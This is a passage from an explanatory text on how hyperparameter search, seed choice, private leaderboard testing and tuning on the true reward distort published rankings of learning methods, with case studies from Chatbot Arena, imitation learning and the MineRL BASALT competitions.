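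Readers can also use the curve to estimate how much search a published score would take. For BiDAF, a widely used question-answering model, Dodge and colleagues needed 55 configurations and 18 GPU-days before the expected best score matched the published one. They suspect that BiDAF's developers relied on intuition as well as heavy tuning, but the BiDAF paper reported neither. Such omissions were normal at the time. In a random sample of 50 experimental papers from EMNLP 2018, a conference on language processing, 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameters, 10% gave the number of configurations tried, and 8% gave the ranges searched.

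Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimator is too low on average whenever $n$ is greater than 1 and scores vary. The cause is the replacement step: two draws can land on the same run, which gives no second chance to do better. Their alternative averages the best score over every set of $n$ different runs:

$$\hat{U}_n = \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_i \, \frac{\binom{i-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}$$

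For the five scores above and $n = 2$, it gives 76.8 instead of 76.3. The bias can change which model appears better. In simulations based on real tuning results for two document classifiers, with 25 runs of each, the original estimator on average favored the simpler network for budgets of 20 to 25, although the other was truly better. Tang and colleagues also showed that a common method of drawing error bars around the curve is unreliable. By a budget of 20, its 95% intervals contained the true value only about 70% of the time.

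Dodge and the rest of the original team responded in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021). They accepted the proof but argued that bias is only part of the error. In simulations with 30 runs, the unbiased estimator varied most from sample to sample, and the original had a lower mean squared error. They then made 100 real runs of each of two text classifiers, repeatedly drew samples of 15 to 30 runs, and counted how often each estimator led to the wrong conclusion about which classifier was better. The unbiased estimator did so more often than the original, and they still recommend the original.

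That test used the full budget, with $n$ equal to $B$, where the unbiased estimator returns the highest score observed. For the five runs above, it gives 80, while the original estimator gives 78.5. The comparison is therefore also evidence against the usual practice of ranking methods by their single best run. For estimating the best score to expect from a tenth of the budget, the two estimators differ little, and either is far more informative than the maximum alone.

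### Published gains under equal tuning

If search budgets distort rankings, then tuning every method equally should shrink or reverse some published gains. *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) tested this on language models. The LSTM, a design from 1997, was the usual baseline, and researchers had reported better results with two newer designs, the recurrent highway network (RHN) and NAS, a design found by automated search. Melis and colleagues tuned all three with the same automatic tool, which took about 1,500 trials for one LSTM. The scores below are perplexities on the Penn Treebank, a standard text collection. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word, so lower is better.

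| Design (24 to 28 million parameters) | Earlier published result | After retuning |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 | 59.7 |

After retuning, the LSTM went from last to first. Retraining with new seeds changed perplexity by about 0.4, and Melis and colleagues treated a difference of 1.0 as reliable, so the LSTM's lead over the other two is more than noise. The earlier LSTM also differed in some design details, so tuning may not explain the whole improvement. The RHN improved least, probably because its inventors had already tuned it heavily. On a third dataset, where models predict single characters, the retuned LSTM and RHN were almost level, and neither matched the best published RHN, which had trained for about ten times as long.

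Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, compared seven versions of the generative adversarial network, or GAN, which learns to produce images by trying to fool a second network that tells real images from fakes. They gave every version the same basic architecture where possible and tried 100 random configurations of each on four image collections, then retrained each winning configuration 50 times with new seeds. Reproducing the work would take almost seven years on one graphics chip. No version was best on every collection. WGAN-GP had the best score on photographs of celebrities, 30.0 against 38.9 for the runner-up (lower is better), but the worst on handwritten digits, 20.3 against 6.7 for the leader. They also found that a worse version with a large search budget could beat a better one with a small budget, and that at small budgets no comparison was statistically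 significant.

In metric learning, which trains a system to place similar images close together, papers had reported accuracy more than double that of decade-old methods. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found several reasons to doubt these gains. A widely cited 2017 paper had used a stronger pretrained network than its competitors; before any further training, that network scored 48.7% on a test with photographs of birds, against 41.1% for the competitors' network. The code for a 2019 paper contained an unreported trick that added two points. In most papers, researchers used no validation set and chose both the hyperparameters and when to stop training by looking at test scores.

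Musgrave and colleagues then trained the methods with the same network and image processing, and tuned each one automatically on data separate from the test set. Most performed about equally well, and the gains over the years were marginal at best. Because they corrected several faults at once, their result doesn't show how much of the apparent progress came from tuning alone.

Chance matters even more in reinforcement learning, where a program's early actions affect the data it later learns from. This applies to alignment methods that use PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Peter Henderson and colleagues examined PPO and three other algorithms on simulated robots. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) recounts that they ran one algorithm ten times with identical hyperparameters and averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning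 curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. All the papers Henderson's team reviewed had used five seeds or fewer.

Researchers can, deliberately or not, make a method look better or worse through their choice of random seeds. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) notes that several known codebases included a search for the best seed, and shows that changing which seeds are averaged can make a baseline look significantly worse. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found that the best settings can depend on the seeds used for tuning. They recommend tuning on one set of seeds and testing on another. In their experiments, automatic search often beat hand-tuned settings and used less compute.

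These problems have persisted with large language models. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) examined optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training. Inventors of new optimizers had reported training 1.4 to 2 times as fast as with AdamW, the standard choice. Wen and colleagues carefully tuned ten optimizers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The best were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on the smallest models but only 1.1 times on the largest. Copying settings from one optimizer to another made comparisons unfair because each optimizer needed its own. Some gain remained after careful tuning, so equal tuning can confirm that an advance is real as well as correct its size.

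*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested methods for improving mathematical reasoning. One popular test, the 2024 AIME, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. Scores on such small tests had standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across random seeds. With a standard deviation of 5 points, the best of five evaluations would beat the average by an expected 5.8 points with no change to the model. When methods were evaluated repeatedly under the same procedure, most reinforcement-learning methods gave much smaller gains than their papers had reported, while training on worked solutions held up better. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still warns readers not to treat one lucky seed as evidence.

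### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Developers can also search over whole models. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the user votes for the better answer. The site fits these votes with the Bradley-Terry formula, which reward models also use, and scales the resulting scores so that a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

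Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many unreleased variants on the site under code names and could publish only the best score. To trace the variants, they collected 5,864 battles between January and March 2025 and asked each model who had trained it. They counted 27 private variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, 10 from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

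The paper also reports a simulation of the benefit of such testing. In its summary of findings, 10 variants raised the best score by about 100 points, but its main text and appendix report about 50 points from 20 variants. The two figures can't describe the same simulation, because more variants should not give a smaller gain. By the formula for the expected maximum, a gain of 100 points from 10 variants needs scores with a standard deviation of about 65, while 50 points from 20 variants needs about 27. The 50-point gain is better documented and would still raise a model's chance of beating an equal opponent from 50% to 57%.

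Singh and colleagues, several of whom worked at the AI company Cohere, then tried it on the real site with Cohere's models. Two identical copies of one model scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. Two variants of a larger model, each slightly better on some internal tests, scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. The margins of error overlapped in both cases. The first gap must be entirely luck, since the copies were identical, and the second may be partly luck.

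Arena's operators replied that the size of the simulated gain came from a spread the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. They calculated that a developer who tested 50 variants with 3,000 votes each would gain about 11 points, which would disappear as new votes came in. They said that any provider could test as many variants as the site had room for, and that their policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. They also defended the practice, arguing that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note supporting the reply, gives the distinction behind this argument, between picking a variant that is truly better and picking one that got lucky votes.

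The two sides nearly agree on how much luck adds to the best score. With 3,000 votes, random error in a score has a standard deviation of about 6.3 points, so the best of 50 identical models would gain about 14 points, close to the operators' figure of 11. The larger gains in the simulation come from real differences between variants. In an example from Singh and colleagues, true scores vary with a standard deviation of 20. Testing 50 such variants would raise the best observed score by about 47 points, and roughly 43 of those would remain however many new votes were collected.

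The operators are right that most of a large gain would reflect a model that voters prefer, but the ranking still isn't a fair comparison of developers or their methods. In another of Singh and colleagues' simulations, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because its developer tested several variants while the other developer submitted only one. A variant that wins votes also may not be better at anything else. In April 2025 the operators said that Meta should have made it clearer that its experimental Llama 4 entry was customized for human preference (statement reprinted in Willison, 2025).

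Arena still lets providers test multiple unreleased variants, but under clearer rules. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, allows every provider to do this, subject to capacity. The operators send the results privately to the provider, and if the model is later released, they mark its score as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. The fresh votes address luck in the earlier results, but the policy doesn't address unequal search, because it doesn't require anyone to publish how many variants a provider tried.

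### Whether a tuned score deserves its rank

Hyperparameter search takes real work, and the operators' defense of it is strong when the table ranks finished models. Chatbot users get the best model from the developer's search without having to run the search themselves, and have little reason to care whether there were two candidates or fifty. But someone who adopts a method gets only a training procedure, and may have to repeat the search on new data.

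The evidence is mixed on whether good hyperparameter settings carry over to new datasets, which affects how much of the search a method's users must repeat. Melis and colleagues trained an LSTM on Wikitext-2 using settings they had found on the Penn Treebank, and its perplexity was 76.3. Tuning it on Wikitext-2 itself lowered perplexity to 65.9, a bigger difference than that between most of the designs they compared. Lucic and colleagues found that good hyperparameter ranges carried over between image datasets for some GANs but not for others. A method whose settings carry over has an advantage that a single best score on one dataset doesn't show.

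A method that improves a great deal with tuning may be the best choice for a team that has the compute to tune it. In Dodge and colleagues' experiment, the convolutional network was the better choice for anyone willing to try more than about ten configurations, while logistic regression was better for a team that can run only five. Ranking either model first would therefore mislead some teams. A curve of score against search budget lets each team compare the models at the budget it has.

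Giving every method the same number of trials is still not fully fair. Lucic and colleagues point out that this favors methods with fewer hyperparameters, which they consider fair because practitioners face the same difficulty. But one trial can take far more compute with one method than with another. People also know from experience where to look for good settings of a popular method, and Dodge and colleagues doubt that anyone can measure how much search this saves. An equal-tuning study that starts from well-known ranges for an old baseline and guessed ranges for a new method could favor the baseline.

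Unequal search budgets still allow some conclusions. Dodge and colleagues note that if a method wins after less search than its rival, more search for the winner wouldn't overturn the result. If it wins after more search, the gain could come from the method, the search or both. Likewise, when researchers tune a new variant of DPO thoroughly but run ordinary DPO with default settings, a win for the variant is only weak evidence that it is the better method, while a win for ordinary DPO would be strong evidence that the variant is worse.

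Hyperparameter search assumes that a team can tell which of its runs is best. A team training a language model can easily check perplexity on held-out text. But a team that uses reward learning because nobody can write down a score for the task has no such metric. It must either ask people to judge every run or use a score that real users of the method would not have.

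## Tuning against a reward that would not exist in practice

Researchers usually test reward learning in MuJoCo, a physics simulator in which jointed figures learn to walk or hop, or on Atari video games, because both have a built-in true reward to check the results against. Many also use that reward, which real users would not have, to choose hyperparameters and to decide which saved version of the system to report. *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning* (Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2021) points out that anyone who had the true reward could train on it directly and would not need imitation.

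Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, made the argument in the *Alignment Newsletter* in 2021 by analogy with language models. Researchers had overestimated how well those models learn from a few examples because they had tuned the prompts on large sets of examples. He suggested that they might also be overestimating algorithms that learn from human feedback, because they tune hyperparameters on the true reward.

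### How the order can reverse

Tuning on the true reward can change the ranking of methods if it raises some scores more than others. Suppose method M scores 900 when its developers tune it on the true reward, and 600 when they tune it on a signal that users would also have, such as similarity to the demonstrations. Method N scores 800 and 780. The usual table shows only the 900 and the 800, so M ranks first. A user, who has to tune without the true reward, would score 180 points higher with N.

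The formula for the best of $n$ runs helps explain such a gap. Let a method's runs have an average true reward of $\mu$ and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between the true reward and the team's selection signal. If the two are jointly normal, the run with the best signal has an expected true reward of

$$\mu + \rho \, c_n \sigma$$

where $c_n$ is the same constant as before, about 1.97 for 25 runs. A team that selects on the true reward itself has $\rho = 1$.

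The example fits this formula if M's 25 runs average 500 with a standard deviation of 204 and a correlation of 0.25, and N's average 700 with a standard deviation of 51 and a correlation of 0.8. Selecting on the true reward adds 400 points to M's average, but a user gets only 100 of them. It adds 100 points to N's average, and a user gets 80 of them. M does worse for users because its results depend more on the settings and its signal is a poorer guide to good settings. More search makes the table more misleading. With 100 runs, M's published score would rise to about 1,010, but a user's result only to about 630.

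### Selecting agents without the true reward

Hussenot and colleagues measured this gap for three algorithms that learn from demonstrations. Behavioral cloning copies the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. Adversarial imitation trains a classifier, called a discriminator, to tell the agent's behavior from the demonstrator's, and rewards the agent for fooling it. Primal Wasserstein imitation learning (PWIL) rewards the agent for staying close to the demonstrated situations and actions. The nine tasks were five MuJoCo locomotion problems from OpenAI Gym and four Adroit problems, in which a simulated hand turns a pen, moves an object, opens a door or hammers a nail.

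The team trained 500 agents for each algorithm on each task, or 13,500 in all, by drawing 100 random configurations for each of five seeds. They then simulated a practitioner who can try only 25 configurations by drawing 25 of the 100, keeping the agent with the best score on a given signal, and looking up its true reward. They repeated this 100 times for each signal.

| Selection signal | What it measures | Result |
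|---|---|---|
| State divergence | Distance between the situations the agent reaches and those in the demonstrations | Best for all three algorithms |
| Action error | Difference between the agent's and the demonstrator's actions in the demonstrated situations | Worse, but reached 75% of the demonstrator's score in some cases |
| Random network distillation | How unfamiliar the agent's situations are to a network trained on the demonstrations | Good on Gym, weaker on Adroit |
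| Imitation return | The reward that the algorithm itself computes | Usually worse than action error |

When Hussenot and colleagues selected hyperparameters using the true reward, all three algorithms matched or beat the demonstrator on almost every task. Behavioral cloning was significantly better than the demonstrator at turning the pen. An algorithm that only copies the demonstrator shouldn't beat it, and they attribute the result to the selection process. When they used the other signals, all three algorithms did much worse on Adroit. They conclude that the usual practice can greatly overestimate how well an algorithm would perform where no reward is available.

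Practitioners can still often find a good agent. When the team used state divergence to choose both the algorithm and its settings, the average score was close to the demonstrator's on both collections.

Replacing the true reward with another signal can introduce a new bias. Behavioral cloning minimizes action error during training, so its agents look best on action error even in tasks where another algorithm earns more true reward. Imitation return is hard to compare in adversarial imitation because the discriminator keeps changing, so the same value can mean different things in two runs or at two points in one run.

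State divergence may not work everywhere either. In *A Comparison of Imitation Learning Algorithms for Bimanual Manipulation*, Drolet, Stepputtis and colleagues (2024) tested six algorithms on a simulated two-armed robot that fits a part with four holes onto four pegs. They found no clear relationship between performance and a similar measure of distance from the expert, and the three algorithms with the highest rewards were the farthest from the expert. But they compared only the best versions of each algorithm, all of which did about as well as the expert or better, so the distance might still separate good runs from bad ones.

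Drolet and colleagues themselves followed the usual practice of searching for the settings with the highest environment reward, and they scored each training run by the best of ten evaluations. They also tested each algorithm after moving its best numerical settings up or down by 15%. GAIL, an adversarial method, had the second-highest reward at its best settings but came last of the six after these changes. A user with no reward to tune on could hardly count on getting within 15% of the best settings.

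### Blind model selection

A system's performance can rise and fall during training, so a team also has to choose which saved version to keep. Blind model selection means making that choice without the true reward. In *Imitation Learning by State-Only Distribution Matching*, Boborzi, Straehle and colleagues (2022) compared their own method, SOIL-TDM, with three others on five simulated locomotion tasks, selecting models both with and without the true reward. The agents learned from demonstrations that, like a video, recorded what happened but not the demonstrator's actions.

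With true-reward selection, SOIL-TDM was competitive with or better than the other methods. Blind selection used signals from each method's own training, such as its loss or estimated reward. Under blind selection, SOIL-TDM matched or beat the others with three exceptions, all on tasks with only two or four demonstrations. Results for the two adversarial methods, OPOLO and f-IRL, varied widely. One of the signals for OPOLO was the policy's loss, which depends on both the policy and the discriminator, so a low loss can mean either a good policy or a weak discriminator.

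This comparison comes from the paper that introduced SOIL-TDM. It used three training runs per condition and tested only how to choose a saved version. The discount factor, which controls how much future rewards count, was 0.7 on two tasks and 0.9 on the other three. A user would also have to choose the discount factor without a reward.

In *Expert Proximity as Surrogate Rewards for Single Demonstration Imitation Learning*, Chiang, Lan and colleagues (2024) gave each learner only one demonstration. They published the scores of versions selected on the true reward and, separately, the average fraction of the score that each method lost under blind selection. The table combines the two to give approximate blind scores for Walker2d, in which a two-legged figure learns to walk. TDIL is the team's own method.

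| Method | Score with true-reward selection | Average loss under blind selection | Approximate blind score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TDIL | 6,300 | 3% | 6,100 |
| f-IRL | 4,746 | 92% | 380 |
| PWIL | 3,391 | 45% | 1,870 |
| CFIL | 2,402 | 50% | 1,200 |
| Behavioral cloning | 299 | 45% | 160 |

Under blind selection, f-IRL falls from second to fourth. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the same calculation moves it from second to third, behind CFIL. That change is less certain because f-IRL's loss, which averaged 27%, varied widely between runs. TDIL stays first on both tasks.

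TDIL's selection signal is the learned reward for the agent's behavior divided by the learned reward for the demonstration. The division is needed because the network that computes the reward gets better at detecting differences as it trains. Without this division, the agent's learned reward rose and then fell on three of the five tasks, but its true reward did not.

The size of the losses depends partly on the signals that Chiang and colleagues chose for the other methods. They used a distance measure for PWIL, as its inventors had, and a training loss for methods whose inventors had suggested no signal. A better signal might have helped f-IRL. But they used the final version of a competing method whenever it scored higher than the version chosen using its signal. That comparison requires the true reward, so the competitors' losses look smaller than a user's would be.

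Even this team used the true reward to tune one version of TDIL, which combines two learned rewards. They chose the weights with a grid search scored by the true reward. This probably gave TDIL little advantage, since it reached the demonstrator's level with a wide range of weights.

Tuning on the true reward has continued. *SynIL* (2026), which learns from imperfect demonstrations, hand-tuned one setting to get the highest correlation with the true reward. *DataMIL* (2025) gives some evidence that teams can do without the true reward. It used a substitute measure to select training data for four simulated robot tasks, and performance was only slightly lower than when it selected the data by the robot's actual success.

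### When the environment gives the goal away

Tuning on the true reward gives the researcher information about the goal, and some environments give it to the learner directly. In Hopper, a MuJoCo task in which a one-legged figure should hop forward, an episode ends when the figure falls. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues in which the agent got the same learned reward at every step. It still reached about 1,000 points of true reward, roughly a third of expert performance.

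The agent had learned nothing about hopping from this reward, but it could collect more of it by staying upright longer. Hopper's true reward includes one point for each step the figure stays upright, and an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, so a figure that stands still earns about 1,000 points.

The constant reward in this experiment was $\log 2$, about 0.69 per step. It comes from a common formula in adversarial imitation, $-\log(1-D)$, where $D$ is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the behavior came from the demonstrator. With $D$ fixed at one half, the formula gives $\log 2$. The formula never gives a negative reward, so it encourages the agent to prolong the episode. Another common formula, $\log D$, never gives a positive reward, so it encourages the agent to end the episode early.

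Kostrikov and colleagues explain in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) that the first formula works well on tasks that reward survival, and that researchers often use the second on tasks with a penalty for each step. The choice of formula can therefore give the learner information about whether surviving is good. Hussenot and colleagues included both formulas in their search, so anyone who uses the true reward to tune over the same options may give the learner part of the goal.

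A constant-reward baseline would show readers how much of a score comes from the environment itself. If an expert scores 3,000 on Hopper and an agent trained on a constant reward scores 1,000, a method that scores 2,000 reaches 67% of the expert's score but closes only half of the gap between that agent and the expert.

Atari games also reveal their goals, because a player who does badly often dies or gets stuck. Shah and colleagues note that agents driven only by curiosity tend to score well on them without receiving a reward. For BASALT, they chose open-ended Minecraft tasks with no built-in reward.

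In offline reinforcement learning, the training data can have the same effect. An offline agent learns from a fixed record of past behavior and cannot try actions itself. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), Shin, Dragan and Brown checked which tasks in D4RL, a popular offline collection, require a learned reward. They found that agents did well on many of them even when trained with a reward of zero or a constant. Offline algorithms usually stay close to the recorded actions, so when a competent agent produced the record, copying it can be enough.

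*Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), an earlier version of the work, kept only tasks on which performance fell by more than 25% without the true reward. These were two mazes, a traffic simulation, a kitchen task, and a version of HalfCheetah whose data came from random actions, which give an agent little worth copying. Even on these tasks, the feedback came from a program rather than people. The program compared two stretches of behavior and picked the one with more true reward.

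### Whether settings carry over from a simulator

Tuning on the true reward would be more defensible if users could do something similar. For example, a robotics team could build a simulation of its task, write a reward for it, tune the method in it, and use the same settings on the real robot. Published scores would then depend only on information that users can get.

Hussenot and colleagues tested a version of this by choosing settings by their true reward on some tasks and applying them to another task in the same collection. Results improved as they used more tasks to choose the settings. But even settings chosen using every other task in the collection did worse than settings chosen by state divergence on the target task. Transfer worked worst on the hardest task in each collection. It also worked better for behavioral cloning than for the other two algorithms, so the ranking of methods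 could depend on whether users transfer settings or tune on the task itself. Using other tasks to choose when to stop training was almost always worse than training to the end.

A simulator may also mislead a team if a program provides the demonstrations. Shah's newsletter summarizes *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, a large study of hyperparameters by Orsini, Raichuk, Hussenot and colleagues. The study found that the best loss function depended on whether the demonstrations came from a trained agent or from people. One reason may be that people sometimes stop to think, so the same situation can lead to an action in one demonstration and a pause in another.

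Perfect transfer of settings between tasks would justify only tuning on the true reward of other tasks and fixing the settings before the test. Researchers usually tune on the test task itself, which uses information that even a team with a simulator lacks.

An experiment could test whether the usual table is still a good guide. Researchers would rank several methods by their simulator scores after tuning on the true reward. They would then set up each method on a real task as a user would, with transferred settings or signals available on that task, and have people judge the resulting behavior. The table would help users choose a method if the two rankings agreed, even if its scores were too high, but not if methods like M fell in the judges' ranking. Hussenot and colleagues' transfers were all between simulated tasks, so their results don't settle the question.

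Users could also ask people to judge every run, but matching the researchers' selection this way would take a lot of work. Hussenot and colleagues evaluated each agent at 20 points during training, mostly over 50 episodes each. For 25 configurations, that is 25,000 episodes. At one minute per episode, a person would need more than 400 hours to judge them all. Judging only the finished agents would take 1,250 episodes, or about 21 hours. A team could judge fewer episodes, but its choice would be noisier. Researchers who select on the true reward avoid this work, and their tables have no column for how much of it a user would have to do.

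## Human feedback and engineering effort in the BASALT competitions

People contribute two kinds of effort to a learning method, feedback and engineering. Feedback is information an algorithm learns from about what people want, such as demonstrations and comparisons. A team can count it in judgments or in hours. Engineering is the work of building the system, including writing scripts, setting rules by hand, and labeling data for components that serve a single task. The two can look much alike. For example, watching two videos and saying which agent built the better house is feedback, while marking the animals in 4,000 screenshots so that a script can find a cow is engineering.

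The difference between human feedback and engineering effort matters to anyone who wants to reuse a method, because a script for building fences doesn't help with an unrelated task. The MineRL BASALT competitions of 2021 and 2022 are a useful case because teams could combine the two and people judged the results.

### Four tasks without a reward

The tasks take place in Minecraft, a video game about exploring and building with blocks. One task is to find a cave, and another is to make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. The other two are to build a pen beside a village house and get a pair of animals into it, and to build a new house in the style of the village without damaging anything. Teams received a written description of each task and recordings of people doing it, but no true reward function to tune on. In their proposal for the 2021 competition, Shah and colleagues allowed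 any method that did not extract hidden information from the game, because they reasoned that the real world places no restrictions on how people build AI systems.

The organizers ran each agent in a fixed set of test worlds and recorded it. A judge then watched two agents attempt the same task in the same world and chose the better one or called a draw. From these choices, the TrueSkill rating system estimated each agent's skill and the uncertainty of that estimate. To combine the tasks, the organizers rescaled each rating $x$ as

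$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\max(\sigma, 1)}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the ratings on that task. They then averaged the four results. The 1 in the denominator keeps tiny differences from turning into large ones. If all the houses are about equally bad and the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.2, an agent 0.2 above the mean scores 0.2 instead of 1.

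*BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports that 65 paid workers spent 273 hours judging the 3,049 comparisons for 2022, or more than five minutes on each. The results table does not show how many hours the teams spent.

### What the limits covered

The 2021 proposal gave a rough limit of $100 of compute and 5 hours of human feedback per task. Shah and colleagues set limits so that the organizers could afford to retrain the top entries to check for cheating. They also wanted to give small teams a chance, rather than have the prize simply go to whoever trained the largest network on the most feedback, and to encourage methods that use feedback efficiently.

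In both years, retraining for all four tasks together was limited to four days of compute and ten hours of feedback, half the feedback hours in the proposal. In 2022, the organizers retrained the finalists' entries on 12 processor cores and one Nvidia K80, a GPU from 2014.

The ten hours covered feedback that people gave while the training code ran. Labels a team made beforehand counted as uploaded data, which was limited to 30 megabytes in 2022. A label that only names a frame in the organizers' videos might take up 50 bytes, so 30 megabytes would hold about 600,000 of them. No rule limited the hours a team could spend writing scripts.

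The rules allowed only ten hours of the human feedback that preference learning depends on, but set almost no limit on engineering effort. At half a minute per comparison, ten hours is enough for 1,200 judgments, or 300 per task.

### The 2022 ranking

In 2022, teams could start from VPT, an OpenAI model that had learned to play Minecraft from online videos and could already walk around and explore. The organizers' baseline trained VPT further on the recordings by behavioral cloning. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports the scores of 11 teams, and the table below shows five of them.

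| Entry | Main approach | Cave | Waterfall | Pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-scoring of two expert players | Human play | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (1st) | Scripts and detectors | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (2nd) | Copying from similar recordings | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| voggite (3rd) | Improved imitation | 0.21 | 0.43 | −0.20 | −0.18 | 0.06 |
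| Baseline | Imitation | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS (9th) | Preferences and imitation | −0.35 | −0.32 | −0.41 | −0.36 | −0.36 |
| KABasalt (11th) | Preferences after imitation | −0.57 | −0.23 | −0.41 | −0.31 | −0.38 |

The paper's text gives GoUp an overall score of 2.09, but that matches neither the sum nor the average of its four task scores.

GoUp's members noticed that all four tasks follow the same pattern of walking around, looking for a target, then doing something there. They used VPT for the walking. To find the targets, they trained detectors and classifiers on hand-labeled images: 10,000 for caves and holes, 4,000 for animals, 10,000 for flat ground and 1,750 for mountain tops. A state machine, a set of rules for moving from one stage of a task to the next, switched control between the components. For the house, the team wrote fixed sequences of actions that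 put up pillars, walls and doors.

KAIROS had people compare videos of the agent as it trained, and fitted a reward model to their choices with the Bradley-Terry formula. The agent learned from that reward and the demonstrations at the same time. KABasalt aimed to train a reward model on preferences after a first phase of imitation. Much of its work went into connecting VPT to two existing code libraries with incompatible interfaces. Other researchers could reuse that work for any task, whereas GoUp's wall-building sequence is useful only for houses, but the table has no column for either kind of engineering.

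Both preference-learning teams finished below the imitation baseline, though only by 0.04 and 0.06. KAIROS scored higher than the baseline on caves and houses and lower on waterfalls and pens. The judges evidently saw no overall benefit from the learned rewards, but differences this small are weak evidence that the rewards made the agents worse. The result also reflects the conditions, since both teams were trying to make reinforcement learning work with a large pretrained model and had to produce code that could be retrained on an old chip with ten hours of feedback.

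GoUp's lead came from the waterfall and house tasks. On caves and pens alone, GoUp and UniTeam were practically level, with averages of 0.295 and 0.29. The judges also answered specific questions about each pair of videos. Using these answers, Milani and colleagues found in *BEDD* that GoUp's agent created waterfalls at a rate closer to that of the human players, but did poorly on every other criterion, including choice of location and picture quality. A programmer can script the steps for pouring out a bucket of water, but it is much harder to specify what makes a waterfall scenic, which is why the competition used human judges.

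### The same team under two methods

The 2021 results were closer. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lists three teams well ahead of the rest: KAIROS at 0.67, obsidian at 0.61 and NotYourRL at 0.55. The fourth team scored 0.05 and the baseline −0.21.

KAIROS won that year with a state machine. People had labeled about 82,000 images to train a classifier that recognized caves, mountains, animals and other features. The agent learned to navigate by imitation, and a human expert designed most of the other behaviors. In the cave task, for example, a script ended the episode as soon as the classifier detected with high confidence that the agent was inside a cave.

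Obsidian used no extra labels and relatively little knowledge of the tasks. It trained an imitation algorithm called IQ-Learn on the organizers' recordings, and between tasks it changed only the list of available actions, the encoding of the inventory, a few hyperparameters and the training length. The organizers thought a second round of judging could plausibly have reordered the top three. KAIROS also won because of a single task, waterfalls, where it scored 2.81. Without that task, its average would have been about −0.05, in fourth place, and obsidian would have led with 0.74.

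NotYourRL trained a reward model but ran out of time to collect human comparisons. Instead, a program labeled the pairs, always ranking human clips above the agent's, the agent's above random behavior, and later moments in an episode above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on every task, but training on it did not visibly improve the agent, so the team submitted the version trained by imitation. None of the top three teams used online human feedback, so a column for hours of such feedback would have shown zero for all of them, including the winner, which used 82,000 labels.

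Several of the same researchers entered as KAIROS again in 2022, this time with preference learning, and finished ninth. Ratings from different years are not comparable, and rival teams could now use VPT for movement. The change of method is still striking because these researchers had just won with a state machine.

### Prizes for what the ranking missed

Milani and colleagues cite KAIROS as an example of the tension between a competition's intent and its metric. The 2022 competition was meant to advance training from human feedback. Milani and colleagues write that entrants in such competitions can usually find a way to place high without meaningfully following the intent. Organizers can ban such methods, as the earlier Minecraft competition MineRL Diamond did, but they then have to check every entry and keep explaining which methods are allowed.

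The BASALT organizers allowed any method and awarded the top three teams $7,000, $4,000 and $3,000. After reading descriptions of the methods and watching the agents, five advisers could also each award $1,000 to a team for its contribution to research. Two chose UniTeam, two chose KABasalt and one chose KAIROS. The advisers tended to prefer elegant and ambitious approaches even when their scores were low, and none chose GoUp.

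The prizes gave teams some reason to try reward learning, but teams had much more reason to score well. The prizes also didn't help later readers of the table, which shows GoUp far ahead and KAIROS near the bottom but doesn't explain why the advisers disagreed. For future competitions, Milani and colleagues recommend a more varied set of baselines, so that teams start with working examples of what the organizers want. That could help considerably, since KABasalt spent so much effort just getting preference learning to run.

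After the second competition, the organizers turned BASALT into a standing benchmark. The BASALT Evaluation and Demonstrations Dataset (BEDD) contains 13,928 videos (361 hours) of people doing the tasks, along with the judges' comparisons, which serve as an initial leaderboard for new methods. The rules require agents to work from screen images in unmodified environments, and people to do the final judging. Milani and colleagues note that some researchers had claimed success on an earlier Minecraft task after building in human knowledge, and ask for such changes to be stated and applied equally to all the methods compared, but the rules do not require researchers to report hours of feedback or engineering.

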